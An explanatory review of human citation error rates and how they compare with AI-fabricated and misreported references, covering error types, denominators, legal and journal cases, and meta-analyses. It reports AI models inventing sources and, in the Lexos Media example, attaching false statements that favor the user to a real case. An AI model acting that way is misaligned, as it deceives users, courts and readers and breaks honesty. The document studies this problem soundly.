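# Human Citation Errors as a Baseline for Judging AI Fabrication

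## Kinds of citation error and how rates are counted

A citation error is a fault in the way a text points to, quotes or reports one of its sources. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 studies of medical writing going back to the 1980s and estimated that about one in six attributed claims gets its source wrong in some way. AI models also misreport sources and sometimes cite works that do not exist, and researchers have measured how often since 2023. Studies of human and AI errors count different kinds of error and divide them by different totals, so the terms need to be defined before human error rates can be used as a baseline for judging an AI research assistant.

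### What a citation is for

Baethge and Jergas write that a scientific citation supports the author's claims, directs readers to earlier work and credits other scholars. The Bluebook, the standard guide to legal citation in the United States, says a legal citation's central function is to let readers find the source efficiently. A student guide from the Claremont Colleges Library adds that a legal citation should also show how much weight the authority carries (which court, which year) and whether it supports the point directly or only by implication.

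In *Fabricated citations*, an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) describe a citation as an implicit promise that a verifiable source exists and supports the claim. Some ways of breaking that promise are much more serious than others. A misspelt author name deprives someone of a little credit and may waste a few minutes of a reader's time. A flawless reference to a paper that does not support the claim is much worse, and a reader cannot detect the error without checking the paper.

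A reference is an entry in the list of sources. In this research, a quotation is any place in the text where the author attributes something to one of those sources, whether paraphrased or inside quotation marks.

### The errors

A bibliographic error is a wrong detail (author, title, year, volume, page) in a reference to a real work. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that software for checking legal citations, while being tested, found several of these errors in American appellate briefs from before the chatbot era. One brief cites *Fuentes v. Shervin*, though the case is *Fuentes v. Shevin*. Another gives volume 624 of a law report instead of volume 642. Medical researchers call these "citation errors", but journalists and AI researchers use that phrase for almost any problem with a source.

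In a quotation error, the source exists but does not support the claim attached to it. Baethge and Jergas retell the standard examples from De Lacey and colleagues, who checked major medical journals in 1985. In one, the claim that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, rested on sources that never mention the syndrome. This is a major error because the claim has no support at all. In the other, an author wrote "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. This is a minor error because the wrong detail does not undermine the argument.

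Major errors also include claims that the source contradicts. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, describes a paper stating that its human subjects' blood levels were below those usually associated with kidney failure. The paper cited a study of lead-poisoned rats in which kidney failure persisted after blood lead had returned to normal.

Distinguishing major errors from minor ones takes judgement. One paper reported no link between blood retinol and cancer, but its source had looked only at breast cancer. Mogull classes this error as minor, though a cancer specialist might well object. Still, raters agree fairly well. Seven of the studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled reported agreement between two raters, and the average kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

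A secondary quotation cites a work for a finding that the work only repeats from another source, as when an author takes the incidence of a disease from a review article and cites the review. The claim may be true, but Baethge and Jergas still count these as errors because the reader does not find the original evidence, the wrong people get the credit, and secondary quotations are themselves often inaccurate. Mogull keeps them separate from errors because nobody has checked whether their content is wrong. The older studies also differ in how they treat them. Of the 15 in Mogull's main analysis, four included secondary quotations in the error count, four reported them separately and seven did not report them. Two studies can therefore report different error rates even if the citing authors were equally careful.

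Two further errors matter most in law. A verbatim misquote puts words in quotation marks that the source does not contain. A wrong pincite names the wrong page or paragraph of the right source. According to Liu and colleagues, a single brief in *Gametek v. Zynga* contained both. It quoted "so theoretical and broad" instead of "so abstract and sweeping", and it cited page 67 of a Supreme Court decision instead of page 68. Neither error changes the argument much, but a court that relies on exact wording has reason to care about both.

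Citing retracted work is a different kind of error, because the author may report the source accurately even though its journal has withdrawn it as unreliable. *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* each retracted a COVID-19 study built on health records from a company called Surgisphere, which had declined to share its raw data for an audit. *Science* examined 200 articles that cite the two studies and found that 52.5% did not mention the retractions, according to Science Surf's blog post *Re-Check your references before submission*. The articles that did mention them made no error, because scholars can cite a retracted paper if they identify it as retracted.

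The last kind of error is the fabricated reference, which points to a work that does not exist. Liu and colleagues describe a Nevada case in which a plaintiff without a lawyer cited a nonexistent decision, "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". The term applies whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible origins. Many AI researchers call such references "hallucinated" instead.

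A language model writes references the way it writes all text, by predicting one fragment after another. References follow rigid templates, according to *GhostCite* (2026), so a model can easily produce a convincing one for a paper that doesn't exist. Retrieval, in which the model searches for documents and reads them before answering, gives it real records to copy. In *Citation integrity in the AI era*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) think this may reduce invented works and wrong details, though a model can still misreport a document it has retrieved.

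The line between a bibliographic error and a fabrication depends partly on where researchers set the threshold. Topaz and colleagues found a reference titled "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". The real paper has a much longer title about people with intellectual disabilities moving into early adulthood, so they classed the reference as a probable error and did not count it as a fabrication. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) takes model-written references that failed a database match and sorts them by how closely they resemble a real title. Of these, 58.3% were probably real papers that narrowly missed the cut-off, and only 6.0% had no resemblance to any real title. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), by contrast, 66% of 100 hallucinated references in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, were completely invented. Part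 of the gap comes from the samples, since the first includes every reference a matching program could not confirm and the second includes only citations already identified as hallucinated. If a "hallucination rate" counts every failed match, most of the references it counts could be near misses.

### What a lookup catches

Jung and colleagues propose that medical journals check references in three layers: whether the cited work exists, whether its details are given correctly, and whether it supports the specific claim. Software can do most of the checking in the first two layers. For the third, they rate automation as low to moderate and want a human editor to decide.

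| Error | Does looking up the reference reveal it? | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Usually | Search several databases for the title |
| Bibliographic error | Yes | Compare the entry with the publisher's record |
| Retracted work | Yes, if the record carries the notice | Look for a retraction notice |
| Verbatim misquote | No | Search the full text for the quoted words |
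| Wrong pincite | No | Open a copy with page numbers at the cited page |
| Secondary quotation | No | Read the passage and see whose finding it is |
| Major or minor quotation error | No | Read the source and compare it with the claim |

Checking that a link works is not enough to verify a reference, because 29% of the 100 NeurIPS references had a working link or identifier that led to an unrelated paper. A failed search also doesn't prove that a citation was invented. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from briefs filed between 2012 and 2021 and could not find 2,854 of them, about a tenth, in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. Most of the missing citations used the numbering systems of two commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis.

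*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the total number of AI-fabricated references without judging each one. Long before ChatGPT, some references in scientific papers failed to match any database because of odd formatting or obscure sources. The paper treats that earlier rate as background and attributes only the excess to AI. This is a sensible way to estimate a total, but an editor can't use it to identify which references are fake.

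Quotation errors have also been studied on a much smaller scale, because people have to read the sources to find them. Zhao and colleagues ran 111 million references through their matching program, while the 46 studies of quotation errors cover about 32,000 quotations in total, over four decades.

### What the rate divides by

Citation error rates commonly use one of five denominators: quotations, references, papers, court filings or queries to an AI system. Mixing them up has already distorted reported human error rates. Most of the medical studies picked references from a paper's source list, checked the quotations attached to them, divided the number of incorrect quotations by the number of references, and reported the result as a percentage. Mogull objects that references and quotations are different units. In four studies that counted both, authors quoted each reference 1.66 times on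 average, and in one extreme case a single reference had 13 quotations.

Dividing errors by references instead of quotations can make the error rate look much higher. One study of orthopaedic journals found 136 quotation errors among 200 references, which looks like an error rate of 68%. Those references carried 398 quotations, so the share of quotations with errors was 34%. Across all 15 studies, Mogull counted 0.241 errors per reference, which is easily misread as an error in about a quarter of all quotations. The actual share was 14.5%.

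Mogull's repair, however, tends to make the error rate too low for some studies. Ten of the 15 studies never reported how many quotations they covered, so Mogull estimated the number by multiplying their references by 1.66. At least four of those ten recorded only the worst error for each reference, so the repair divides a count capped at one per reference by an estimate of all the quotations. Baethge and Jergas used the same repair with a ratio of 1.56. In their results, studies with an estimated denominator averaged 12.7%, against 21.5% for the rest, which is consistent with this bias. They call their approach conservative, which seems right.

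Rates per paper are even less comparable to rates per reference, because a paper counts as affected if it contains just one bad reference. If each reference independently has a probability p of being fabricated, a paper with n references contains at least one fabrication with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1% and n at 40, the same level of accuracy gives a rate of 1% per reference and 33% per paper.

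In practice, fabricated references tend to cluster in the same papers, which narrows the gap between per-reference and per-paper rates but doesn't close it. Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or one in 24,000. These appeared in 2,810 of 2,471,758 papers, or one in 880. Both rates are correct, but they differ by a factor of 27. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the estimated share of references that were hallucinated in August 2025 ranged from 0.21% to 1.91% across four collections of papers, while the share of papers with at least one had risen by 2 to 23 percentage points. Comparing a per-paper rate for AI with a per-reference rate for people makes AI look far worse than the data warrant, and the reverse comparison favors AI just as much.

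Careful sources can also be unclear about units. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), a news report on the Topaz audit, gives two figures for early 2026: one paper in 277 affected, and a fabrication rate of 56.9 per 10,000 papers. One in 277 is only about 36 per 10,000. The higher figure apparently counts fabricated references, so a paper with three of them counts three times.

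Counts of fabricated citations in court filings often have no denominator. Liu and colleagues have identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, but a count of known cases doesn't measure their share of all filings. In a separate experiment, they did measure a rate, the share of a model's case citations that were fabricated. Newer models put more citations into each document, so the share of documents with at least one fabrication can rise while the share of citations that are fabricated falls.

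A rate per query is the share of questions to which an AI system gives an answer containing an error. Like a rate per paper, it depends on the number of citations, because an answer with thirty citations has many more chances to contain an error than an answer with two. For quotation errors, there are few human figures to compare it with. Baethge and Jergas planned to report the share of articles containing at least one quotation error, but dropped the idea because too many of the studies did not give that figure.

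## Four views on what AI research assistants should be measured against

In a New York foreclosure appeal, *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier* (2026), the borrower's lawyer cited at least 23 nonexistent cases across five filings. He reluctantly conceded that he had used AI, and at oral argument he estimated that 90% of his citations were accurate. The judges of the Appellate Division, Third Department, wrote that such a rate, even if true, was "simply unacceptable by any measure of candor to any court". They fined him $5,000 for the citations.

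By the standards of published medicine, 90% is not bad, since Baethge and Jergas estimate that about one quotation in six is wrong, an accuracy of roughly 83%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the medical one counts small slips and covers only sources that exist. The judges also had another reason to object, since over half of the fake cases were filed after the lawyer knew about the problem. Counsel in *Flycatcher v. Affable Ave.* tried the same defence, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), pleading that "only" 14 of 60 cases were hallucinated, and the court entered a default judgment against the client.

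Whether such a plea from a lawyer or the maker of an AI research assistant should count for anything depends on the standard used. Some people compare AI with what humans achieve. Others reject invented sources, however rare. Others care more about whether real sources support the claims, and still others hold whoever checks and signs the work responsible. These views overlap, and some people hold more than one.

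### Parity with people

The case for parity is practical. Someone who rejects a tool because it makes mistakes will do the work another way that also produces mistakes.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the best-known version of this view in May 2025. He told reporters that models "probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", and added that broadcasters, politicians and people in every profession make mistakes all the time, according to *AI models hallucinate less than humans*, a TechCrunch report republished by BusinessGhana. Amodei offered this as a suspicion and said that it depends on how you measure it. His claim was hard to check because most hallucination benchmarks at the time compared models with one another, not with people. He was also answering a different question, whether hallucination stands in the way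 of human-level AI, and a system could be as intelligent as a person but still be a poor choice for compiling a bibliography.

In a 2024 opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta argued that lawyers "hallucinate" too, when they shade the facts or leave out cases that hurt their side, according to *11th Circuit Concurrence Makes Modest Proposal*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Newsom was defending the use of language models to find the ordinary meaning of a word, a narrow task in which he thought they were less likely to hallucinate.

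Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, proposes a testable standard. He writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026) that what matters is "whether lawyers using AI outperform comparable lawyers who do not". He and his colleagues randomly assigned upper-level law students to do realistic legal tasks with a retrieval-based legal tool, a reasoning model, or no AI. The students with AI produced better work on several tasks, and their productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of the six. This is good evidence that the tools help, but weaker evidence about citations, because Schwarcz reports overall quality and speed but not a separate rate for citation errors.

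*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues that AI should meet a higher standard than people do. It proposes that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that AI systems of the day should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The law is less strict with people, often punishing a falsehood only if the speaker meant to deceive or the falsehood did harm.

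They argue partly from accountability. A person who lies can lose a reputation, a job or a lawsuit, but an AI system has no social standing to protect, and whoever deployed it can plausibly deny having wanted the falsehood. They also argue that the standard may be easier for AI systems to meet. People find it very hard to avoid negligent falsehoods, and even scientists and lawyers in court, who train extensively for it, make mistakes. A developer might build a system that cannot breach the standard, record everything it writes and automate much of the checking.

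Evans and colleagues accept that people fall short, but they think this justifies leniency only towards people, not machines. They compare each AI system with what other AI systems can do. By this standard, a research assistant that can search library catalogues and still cites a nonexistent paper would fail, however often people make the same mistake. They don't demand perfection. In 2021 they wrote that nobody yet knew how to build systems that consistently meet a high standard, and they would let the minimum rise over time.

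### No tolerance for invented sources

Many editors and judges think that inventing a source is a different kind of wrong from misreading one, and that the human rate of misreading therefore does not excuse it. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, says in Naddaf and Quill's *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (2026) that citations were often inaccurate before generative AI, but that fabricated ones are "a whole different problem". In the subtitle of *ChatGPT* (2023), the journal editor Robin Emsley calls the chatbot's inventions "fabrications and falsifications", objecting to the milder word "hallucinations".

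In *LeTennier*, the Third Department based the distinction on New York's rules, which let a lawyer argue for extending, changing or reversing existing law. Even an ambitious argument from a real case can therefore be legitimate, but an invented case is not existing law, so there is nothing to extend. The court added that fake citations may be punished even when the legal principle they are cited for is correct, because the other side and the judges still spend time and money on them.

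In science the argument is mostly about trust. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse who works on detecting fabricated papers, compares a paper with hallucinated citations to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts". Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, want journals to retract every such paper. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) quotes their reason, which is that authors "incur responsibility for the entire content of that paper". A peer reviewer commenting under that report argued that a fabricated citation proves the author never read the source. An author who misreports a source may at least have opened it. Futurism's *Check Your Work* (2026) reports that arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before journals publish them, has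 announced bans of up to a year.

Maxim Topaz, who led the audit of biomedical papers, would not go as far as Bauchner and Rivara. He favors retraction when fabricated references are central to a paper's conclusions, as in one paper where 18 of 30 references appear to be fabricated. For one or two incidental ones, he told Retraction Watch, a correction may be more proportionate. That covers most cases, because 91% of the affected papers had only one or two, and he thinks many were honest mistakes by authors who didn't check the AI's output. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) also consider the citation's role, and would treat an invented one as misconduct when it serves as data, as it can in a literature review.

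Cabanac's own experience shows that a flat rule is hard to apply. A paper in a dental journal cited a work under his name, with a title resembling that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. The entry named *Nature* as the journal and gave an identifier that did not lead to the preprint. One of the paper's co-authors told Naddaf and Quill that the reference came from an AI suggestion, slipped in during drafting and did not affect the conclusions. The journal corrected it. The reference is fabricated if judged by the printed entry, but a badly garbled reference to a real work if judged by what the correction put in its place.

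People who hold the no-tolerance view also tend to assume that humans rarely invent sources. Resnik and Hosseini suppose that citations fabricated by humans are "quite rare" and know of no reports of any. Liu and colleagues write that fabrications in court filings were rare before AI, though they point to a made-up citation in a 2009 federal case in Puerto Rico. Neither group supports its claim with a measured rate.

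### Support before existence

Hosseini thinks fabrication is a different problem, but a less important one than AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete without being wholly invented. He told Retraction Watch that researchers are "far from being able to even detect them". He called the biomedical audit "simplistic" and its target "low-hanging fruit".

In *LeTennier*, for example, the lawyer cited a real case as well as the invented ones. He or she cited *Wells Fargo Bank v Erobobo* for the rule that a foreclosure is void if the trust holding the mortgage was not properly formed. A search finds the case immediately, but a reader has to open the decision to learn that the court held the opposite.

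The Third Department observed that when generative AI misstates what a real case decided, the error often favors the user. The New York State Bar Association describes an example from *Lexos Media v. Overstock.com*, which involved a prompt instructing ChatGPT to act as a judge and write an order denying a motion, with supporting case law. ChatGPT cited a real case and attached favorable but false statements to it. An error that favors the user is worse than a random one because the user has less reason to doubt it. Liu and colleagues call this kind of misrepresentation "most likely to distort legal outcomes".

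A standard that puts support first still counts fabrications as errors, since a work that doesn't exist supports nothing. It also makes the human record relevant, because people often cite real sources for claims those sources don't support. The New York State Bar Association remarks that there is nothing new about lawyers distorting what a case means. When one commenter at Retraction Watch asked whether journals should automatically retract papers that make this error, another replied that of course they should, every one. Quotation errors are so common that this policy would remove a large share of the medical literature. Few people who favor zero tolerance for invented sources would accept it, which suggests that they are relying on something other than the harm to the reader. Part of the reason is probably that an editor can prove that a source doesn't exist far more easily than that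 a claim is unsupported.

### Checking before error rates

The fourth view holds that the lawyer's 90% is the wrong number to argue about. The Third Department compared AI output to work from a paralegal, an intern or another attorney. Whoever signs must still "fact check and cite check every document filed with a court". A lawyer who files a draft unread can't defend it by citing the usual accuracy of the intern or tool that produced it.

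Professional bodies have mostly taken this view. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reviews the documents that govern AI use in New York's courts, including a 2024 American Bar Association ethics opinion. Under that opinion, lawyers should understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations" and verify its output as much as the tool and task require. A model rule that New York's court system adopted in 2026 requires users to "independently ensure" that their filings contain nothing fictitious.

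Liu and colleagues reach a similar position from the data. They argue that "attention must shift to verification" because better models will not remove the need for it. Newer models cite more cases, and more obscure ones, which are harder to verify. In their experiment, the median case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited over 500 times, compared with 105 times for one version of GPT-4o. Easier drafting is also likely to mean more filings, so the total amount of checking can grow even if each citation becomes more reliable. When the people filing don't check their citations, opposing lawyers, clerks and judges have to.

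Williams, who works for New York's Appellate Division, objects that courts are using procedure to fill a gap in the evidence. A rule requiring verification doesn't specify how much a particular tool needs. The firm in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* had told its lawyers in writing to verify AI output independently, and one of them still filed hallucinated material. Reviewing a draft also can't reveal what it leaves out. If the tool missed the controlling case, a lawyer can find out only by redoing the research.

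The bar association's opinion also lets lawyers check less when earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool, which makes the tool's error rate part of the standard again. If a share e of a tool's citations are wrong and a reviewer fixes a share c of those errors, a share e(1 − c) of the citations remain wrong. A tool that is wrong 10% of the time, with a reviewer who fixes 90% of the errors, leaves 1% wrong. A tool that is wrong 3% of the time, with a reviewer who fixes half, leaves 1.5%. The less accurate tool can therefore lead to the more accurate document, but nobody can tell whether it does without measuring both e and c. Williams adds severity as a third quantity and finds that existing studies of legal AI measure only how often particular tools fail. Checking can also use up most of the time that the tool saved.

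### What a fair human baseline requires

Parity obviously needs a human figure. So does the checking view, because c is a human error rate whenever the reviewer is a person.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, lists what reports should disclose about a human baseline. Its requirements apply fairly directly to citations. AI developers have often omitted these details. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images and found that only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. The table applies the standard to citations and adds the time limit.

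| What to report | Why it matters for citations |
|---|---|
| How many people took part, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them | A specialist and a first-year student will misread different things |
| What resources they could use | Someone citing from memory makes errors that someone with the full text does not |
| How long they had | A rushed reader may stop at the abstract |
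| The human score, on the same measure as the AI score | Errors per reference and errors per quotation can differ by a factor of two |
| Any remaining differences between the human and AI tests | One side may have had an editor |

Most human citation figures fall short on the last of these. They come from published papers, whose authors chose the topic, often spent months on the work and then went through peer review. Many AI figures come from raw answers to someone else's question. A fair comparison would use human drafts from before review or put the AI's draft through the same review. Where a human comparison isn't appropriate or feasible, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to explain why and to offer another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models. People who reject parity for invented sources could reasonably take that option.

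### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values. The *LeTennier* judges objected to a lack of candor, and no statistic about medical journals would have resolved that objection. Much of the rest is about facts that researchers can measure.

One question is how often scholars misreport sources when studies use consistent definitions and denominators. If careful scholars misreport one source in six, requiring AI's citations to support its claims almost every time would hold it to a much higher standard than scholars have been held to. But if most of those errors are trivial, human error is a much weaker excuse for AI's mistakes.

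Another question is how often people invented sources before chatbots. If they did so often, the supposed difference in kind between human and AI errors would be a difference of degree, and pleas like the one in *LeTennier* would look less absurd. If they almost never did, a standard of parity with humans would add nothing on fabrication, because AI would also have to invent almost no sources.

Testing Amodei's suspicion would require having people and models do the same task and scoring them the same way. The results could easily differ between fabricated references and unsupported claims.

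The checking view depends on what reviewers and software catch. If they reliably find invented cases but miss most misstated ones, a signature protects the reader from the errors that are easiest to find but not from most misstatements, which Hosseini considers the bigger problem.

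## How often scholars misreport the works they cite

Researchers have checked quotations in medical journals far more often than in any other field, and two reviews have pooled the results. Baethge and Jergas estimated that 16.9% of quotations were wrong, and Mogull estimated 14.5%. An older estimate for medicine is 25.4%, and studies of general science and history journals also found rates of about 25%. Much of the gap between these numbers comes from how researchers counted. The rate of serious errors varies less than the overall error rate.

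### The medical estimate

Baethge and Jergas looked for every study, in any language, that compared claims in medical texts with the sources cited for them. They found 46, published between 1985 and 2024 and covering 22 medical fields in 14 countries. Each study checked between 43 and 5,973 citations.

| Type of error | Studies | Pooled rate | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
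| All errors | 46 | 16.9% | 14.1% to 20.0% | 5% to 46% |
| Major | 36 | 8.0% | 6.4% to 10.0% | 2% to 26% |
| Minor | 36 | 7.8% | 5.7% to 10.5% | 1% to 38% |
| Secondary quotations | 18 | 5.3% | 3.3% to 8.5% | 1% to 36% |

The last three rows add up to more than the first because each row draws on a different set of studies. On these averages, a paper with 50 quotations contains errors in eight or nine of them, and about four of those errors are major.

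In a new study of a different set of journals, the rate for all errors would probably fall between 5% and 46%. This range is the prediction interval, whereas the confidence interval describes how precisely the studies estimate the average. Existing studies vary almost as much. After Mogull recalculated 15 of them on the same basis, their rates ran from 4.1% in one set of psychiatry journals to 34.2% in one set of orthopaedic journals. An AI tool that misreported 10% of its sources would therefore do better than the medical average but worse than the people who write for some journals. Baethge and Jergas advise against relying on the exact figures.

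They found no sign that authors have become more careful. When they plotted each study's error rate against the years in which the quotations appeared, the line was almost flat. Slow change is still possible, because the 95% interval around the slope, converted back into percentages, allows a fall from 17% to about 13% over ten years or a rise to about 20%.

The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so almost all came before ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. Baethge and Jergas suggest that their estimate may be among the last that AI has barely affected. This makes it a cleaner human baseline than papers published now are likely to provide.

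Readers have few ways to predict which papers quote accurately. Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, had slightly fewer errors. The correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in error rates. Surgical and non-surgical fields had similar overall rates. Of 16 studies that tested whether papers with longer reference lists were less accurate, 14 found no link.

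Most of the 46 studies examined original research articles, and few examined reviews. This limits the comparison with AI, because an AI research assistant that summarises a body of work is writing something closer to a review.

### Why the estimate fell from 25% to 17%

Jergas and Baethge (2015), in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, pooled 28 studies and estimated that 25.4% of references were wrong or problematic. The same two researchers used a different denominator in 2025, so their lower figure that year is not evidence that scholars had improved.

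The 2015 analysis mostly divided errors by the number of references. The 2025 analysis divided them by the number of quotations, which it estimated at 1.56 per reference where a study had not reported it. Applying the new method to the 28 older studies gave an error rate of 17.0%, almost the same as the current estimate, so the change of method accounts for essentially the whole drop in the rate.

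The new method may overcorrect. The error rate was 12.7% in the 22 studies whose number of quotations was estimated and 21.5% in the other 24, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). The two groups might cover different journals, but some of the 22 studies counted at most one error per reference, which would also lower the estimated rate. Using only the studies that needed no such estimate would put the human error rate nearer one in five than one in six.

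A little more evidence points the same way. In the 2015 review, the six studies with a true count of quotations averaged 21.8%, though the confidence interval ran from 10.5% to 40.0%. In 2025, Baethge and Jergas also used a standard test to estimate what unpublished studies would have found. Adding those hypothetical studies raised the overall rate from 16.9% to 18.7%.

Mogull's figure of 14.5% (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 18.6%) is lower partly because Mogull left out secondary quotations wherever the original data allowed, and used only studies meant to represent a whole specialty or medicine in general. Mogull also had to estimate the number of quotations for most of the studies, so the same overcorrection may apply.

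The two reviews differ less on major errors than on total errors. Mogull counted 521 major errors in an estimated 5,535 quotations, or 9.4%, while Baethge and Jergas found a rate of 8.0%. Mogull's figure may be slightly high, because several of the original studies kept only the worst error for each reference. By these estimates, somewhere between one in thirteen and one in ten medical quotations credits a source with something it does not support.

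### Whether the raters are too strict

All of these figures depend on someone's judgement that a quotation is wrong. If researchers who check for errors tend to be pedantic, the figures overstate the human error rate, and anyone who uses them as a standard for AI will tolerate too many errors from it.

The average kappa of 0.73 suggests how much the choice of rater matters. If two raters with that level of agreement each marked 17 out of 100 quotations as wrong, they would agree on about 13 errors, and each would mark about four quotations that the other had passed. Counting only the errors both raters marked would give a rate of about 13%, and counting those either marked would give about 21%. In many of the studies the raters settled their differences by consensus, so the published rates probably lie between those two figures.

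Raters seem to disagree mostly about minor errors. Of the studies in the 2015 review, only the one by Reddy and colleagues reported separate kappas for major and minor errors, and its kappa for minor errors was just 0.26. The pooled rate for minor errors therefore deserves less trust than the rate for major ones.

Some of the variation that looks like inconsistent rating reflects real differences between journals. Two teams checked orthopaedic journals about two years apart, and after Mogull's recalculation the error rate was 34.2% in one study and 17.9% in the other. But the teams nearly agreed on the two journals they had both sampled. They found error rates of 22.8% and 20.0% for the American edition of the *Journal of Bone and Joint Surgery*, and 15.8% and 16.2% for the British edition.

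Many raters have also been deliberately lenient. Jergas and Baethge give the example of a sentence saying that psychiatrists have long debated some question, followed by a few references. Strictly, the sentence needs a source showing that the debate has gone on for a long time. In an earlier study, Baethge and a colleague accepted papers that were merely examples of the debate, and this seems to have been the usual approach in the studies Jergas and Baethge pooled. Studies with better methods did not find lower error rates. In the 2015 review, studies with randomly chosen references and at least two raters had an average error rate of 29.9%, against 21.5% for the rest, though chance could explain the difference.

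A more direct test is to ask the people who wrote the cited works. Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, used software to collect citations and the surrounding paragraphs from open-access articles by five publishers. After removing self-citations, they emailed the cited papers' corresponding authors and showed each author one citation of their work. They received 2,648 replies, from every broad academic field.

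Of these authors, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate, almost exactly the rate Baethge and Jergas got from outside raters. In answer to a separate question, 6.5% said their article was unrelated to the claim and 1.6% said it contradicted the claim. Together these make up 8.1%, close to the pooled rate of 8.0% for major errors in medicine.

The two results probably match more closely than either method's reliability would justify. Only about 2% of the people invited to the survey took part. Wakeling and colleagues attribute this to spam filters, but authors with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond. An "inappropriate" citation also isn't always inaccurate, since some respondents only thought that another paper would have been a better choice.

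Still, the respondents don't seem touchy. About a quarter said the citing article oversimplified their work, but 43.7% of that group considered the citation appropriate anyway. One of them wrote, "There's obviously more nuance than their statement but it's good enough." Some complaints were about plain mistakes. One respondent thought the citing authors had picked the paper only because its title contained the word "transporter".

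Accuracy also depended heavily on which part of a paper the citation used. Among the cited authors who responded, 83.2% found the citation appropriate when it concerned a central element of their article, but only 38.7% did when it concerned a background element.

Another study that consulted the cited authors found a lower error rate, 9.2%. In this study, described by Wakeling and colleagues, Pavlovic and a large team checked 7,438 citations of 27 highly cited biomedical papers that team members had written. Three members reviewed each citation and asked the cited paper's first author about possible errors. With only 27 cited papers, the result may partly reflect how easy those papers were to report correctly, but it shows that a careful check can give a rate well below one in six.

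### Other fields

Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations and found an error rate of 25%. According to Times Higher Education, they took equal numbers from *Nature*, *Nature Communications*, *Science*, *Science Advances* and *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which are among the most prestigious journals in the world.

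About half of that 25% is not misreporting in the usual sense. Smith and Cumberledge judged 12.9% of the citations "impossible to substantiate", meaning that no outside source could have supported the claim. In some papers, the whole methods section was one sentence saying that the team had used the same methods as an earlier paper. The earlier paper can't show whether the later team followed every step. It is fair to criticize scientists for writing this way, but these teams had not necessarily misreported the earlier paper.

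Without that category, the error rate is 12.1%. The sources did not support 8.5% of the citations and supported another 3.6% only in part. The 8.5% is again close to the rate of major errors in medicine, although it amounts to only about 21 citations in a sample of 250.

The same two researchers then checked citations in five history journals with a colleague, Benjamin Riley. *Selected Citations from American Historical Review, Economic History Review, Isis* (Cumberledge, Smith and Riley, 2021) lists these citations and shows whether each one fully supported, partly supported or did not support the claim. The researchers found an error rate of 24.27%, according to The College Fix's *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate*. They think the true rate is probably higher, because the citation conventions in some history journals made errors hard to identify.

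Cumberledge told The College Fix that the main cause seems to be "simple negligence", though he has no data on causes. Authors copy the wrong number from a table, or take a claim and its reference from a secondary source without opening the original. In *History’s Footnote Problem*, a response to the study, the historian Douma (2023) finds the 25% figure high "but not improbable". Douma adds that footnotes can also get switched innocently while an author revises a paragraph.

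Education researchers seem to do somewhat better. In a 2022 study, Lazonder and Janssen checked between 400 and 500 citations in their field. Half of the errors they found were minor slips that did not affect the quality of the research, according to Radboud University's *Educational researchers quite good at citing each other*. Jergas and Baethge report that a check of 306 references in ecology found that 7.2% did not support the claim they were cited for, 11.1% were ambiguous and 5.6% were secondary quotations.

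The table compares the studies that give a separate rate for serious errors, meaning major errors or their nearest equivalent.

| Source | Field | All errors | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baethge and Jergas | Medicine | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| Mogull | Medicine, original research | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| Wakeling and colleagues | All fields, rated by cited authors | 16.6% | 8.1% |
| Smith and Cumberledge | General science | 25% | 8.5% |
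| Ecology study described by Jergas and Baethge | Ecology | 23.9% | 7.2% |

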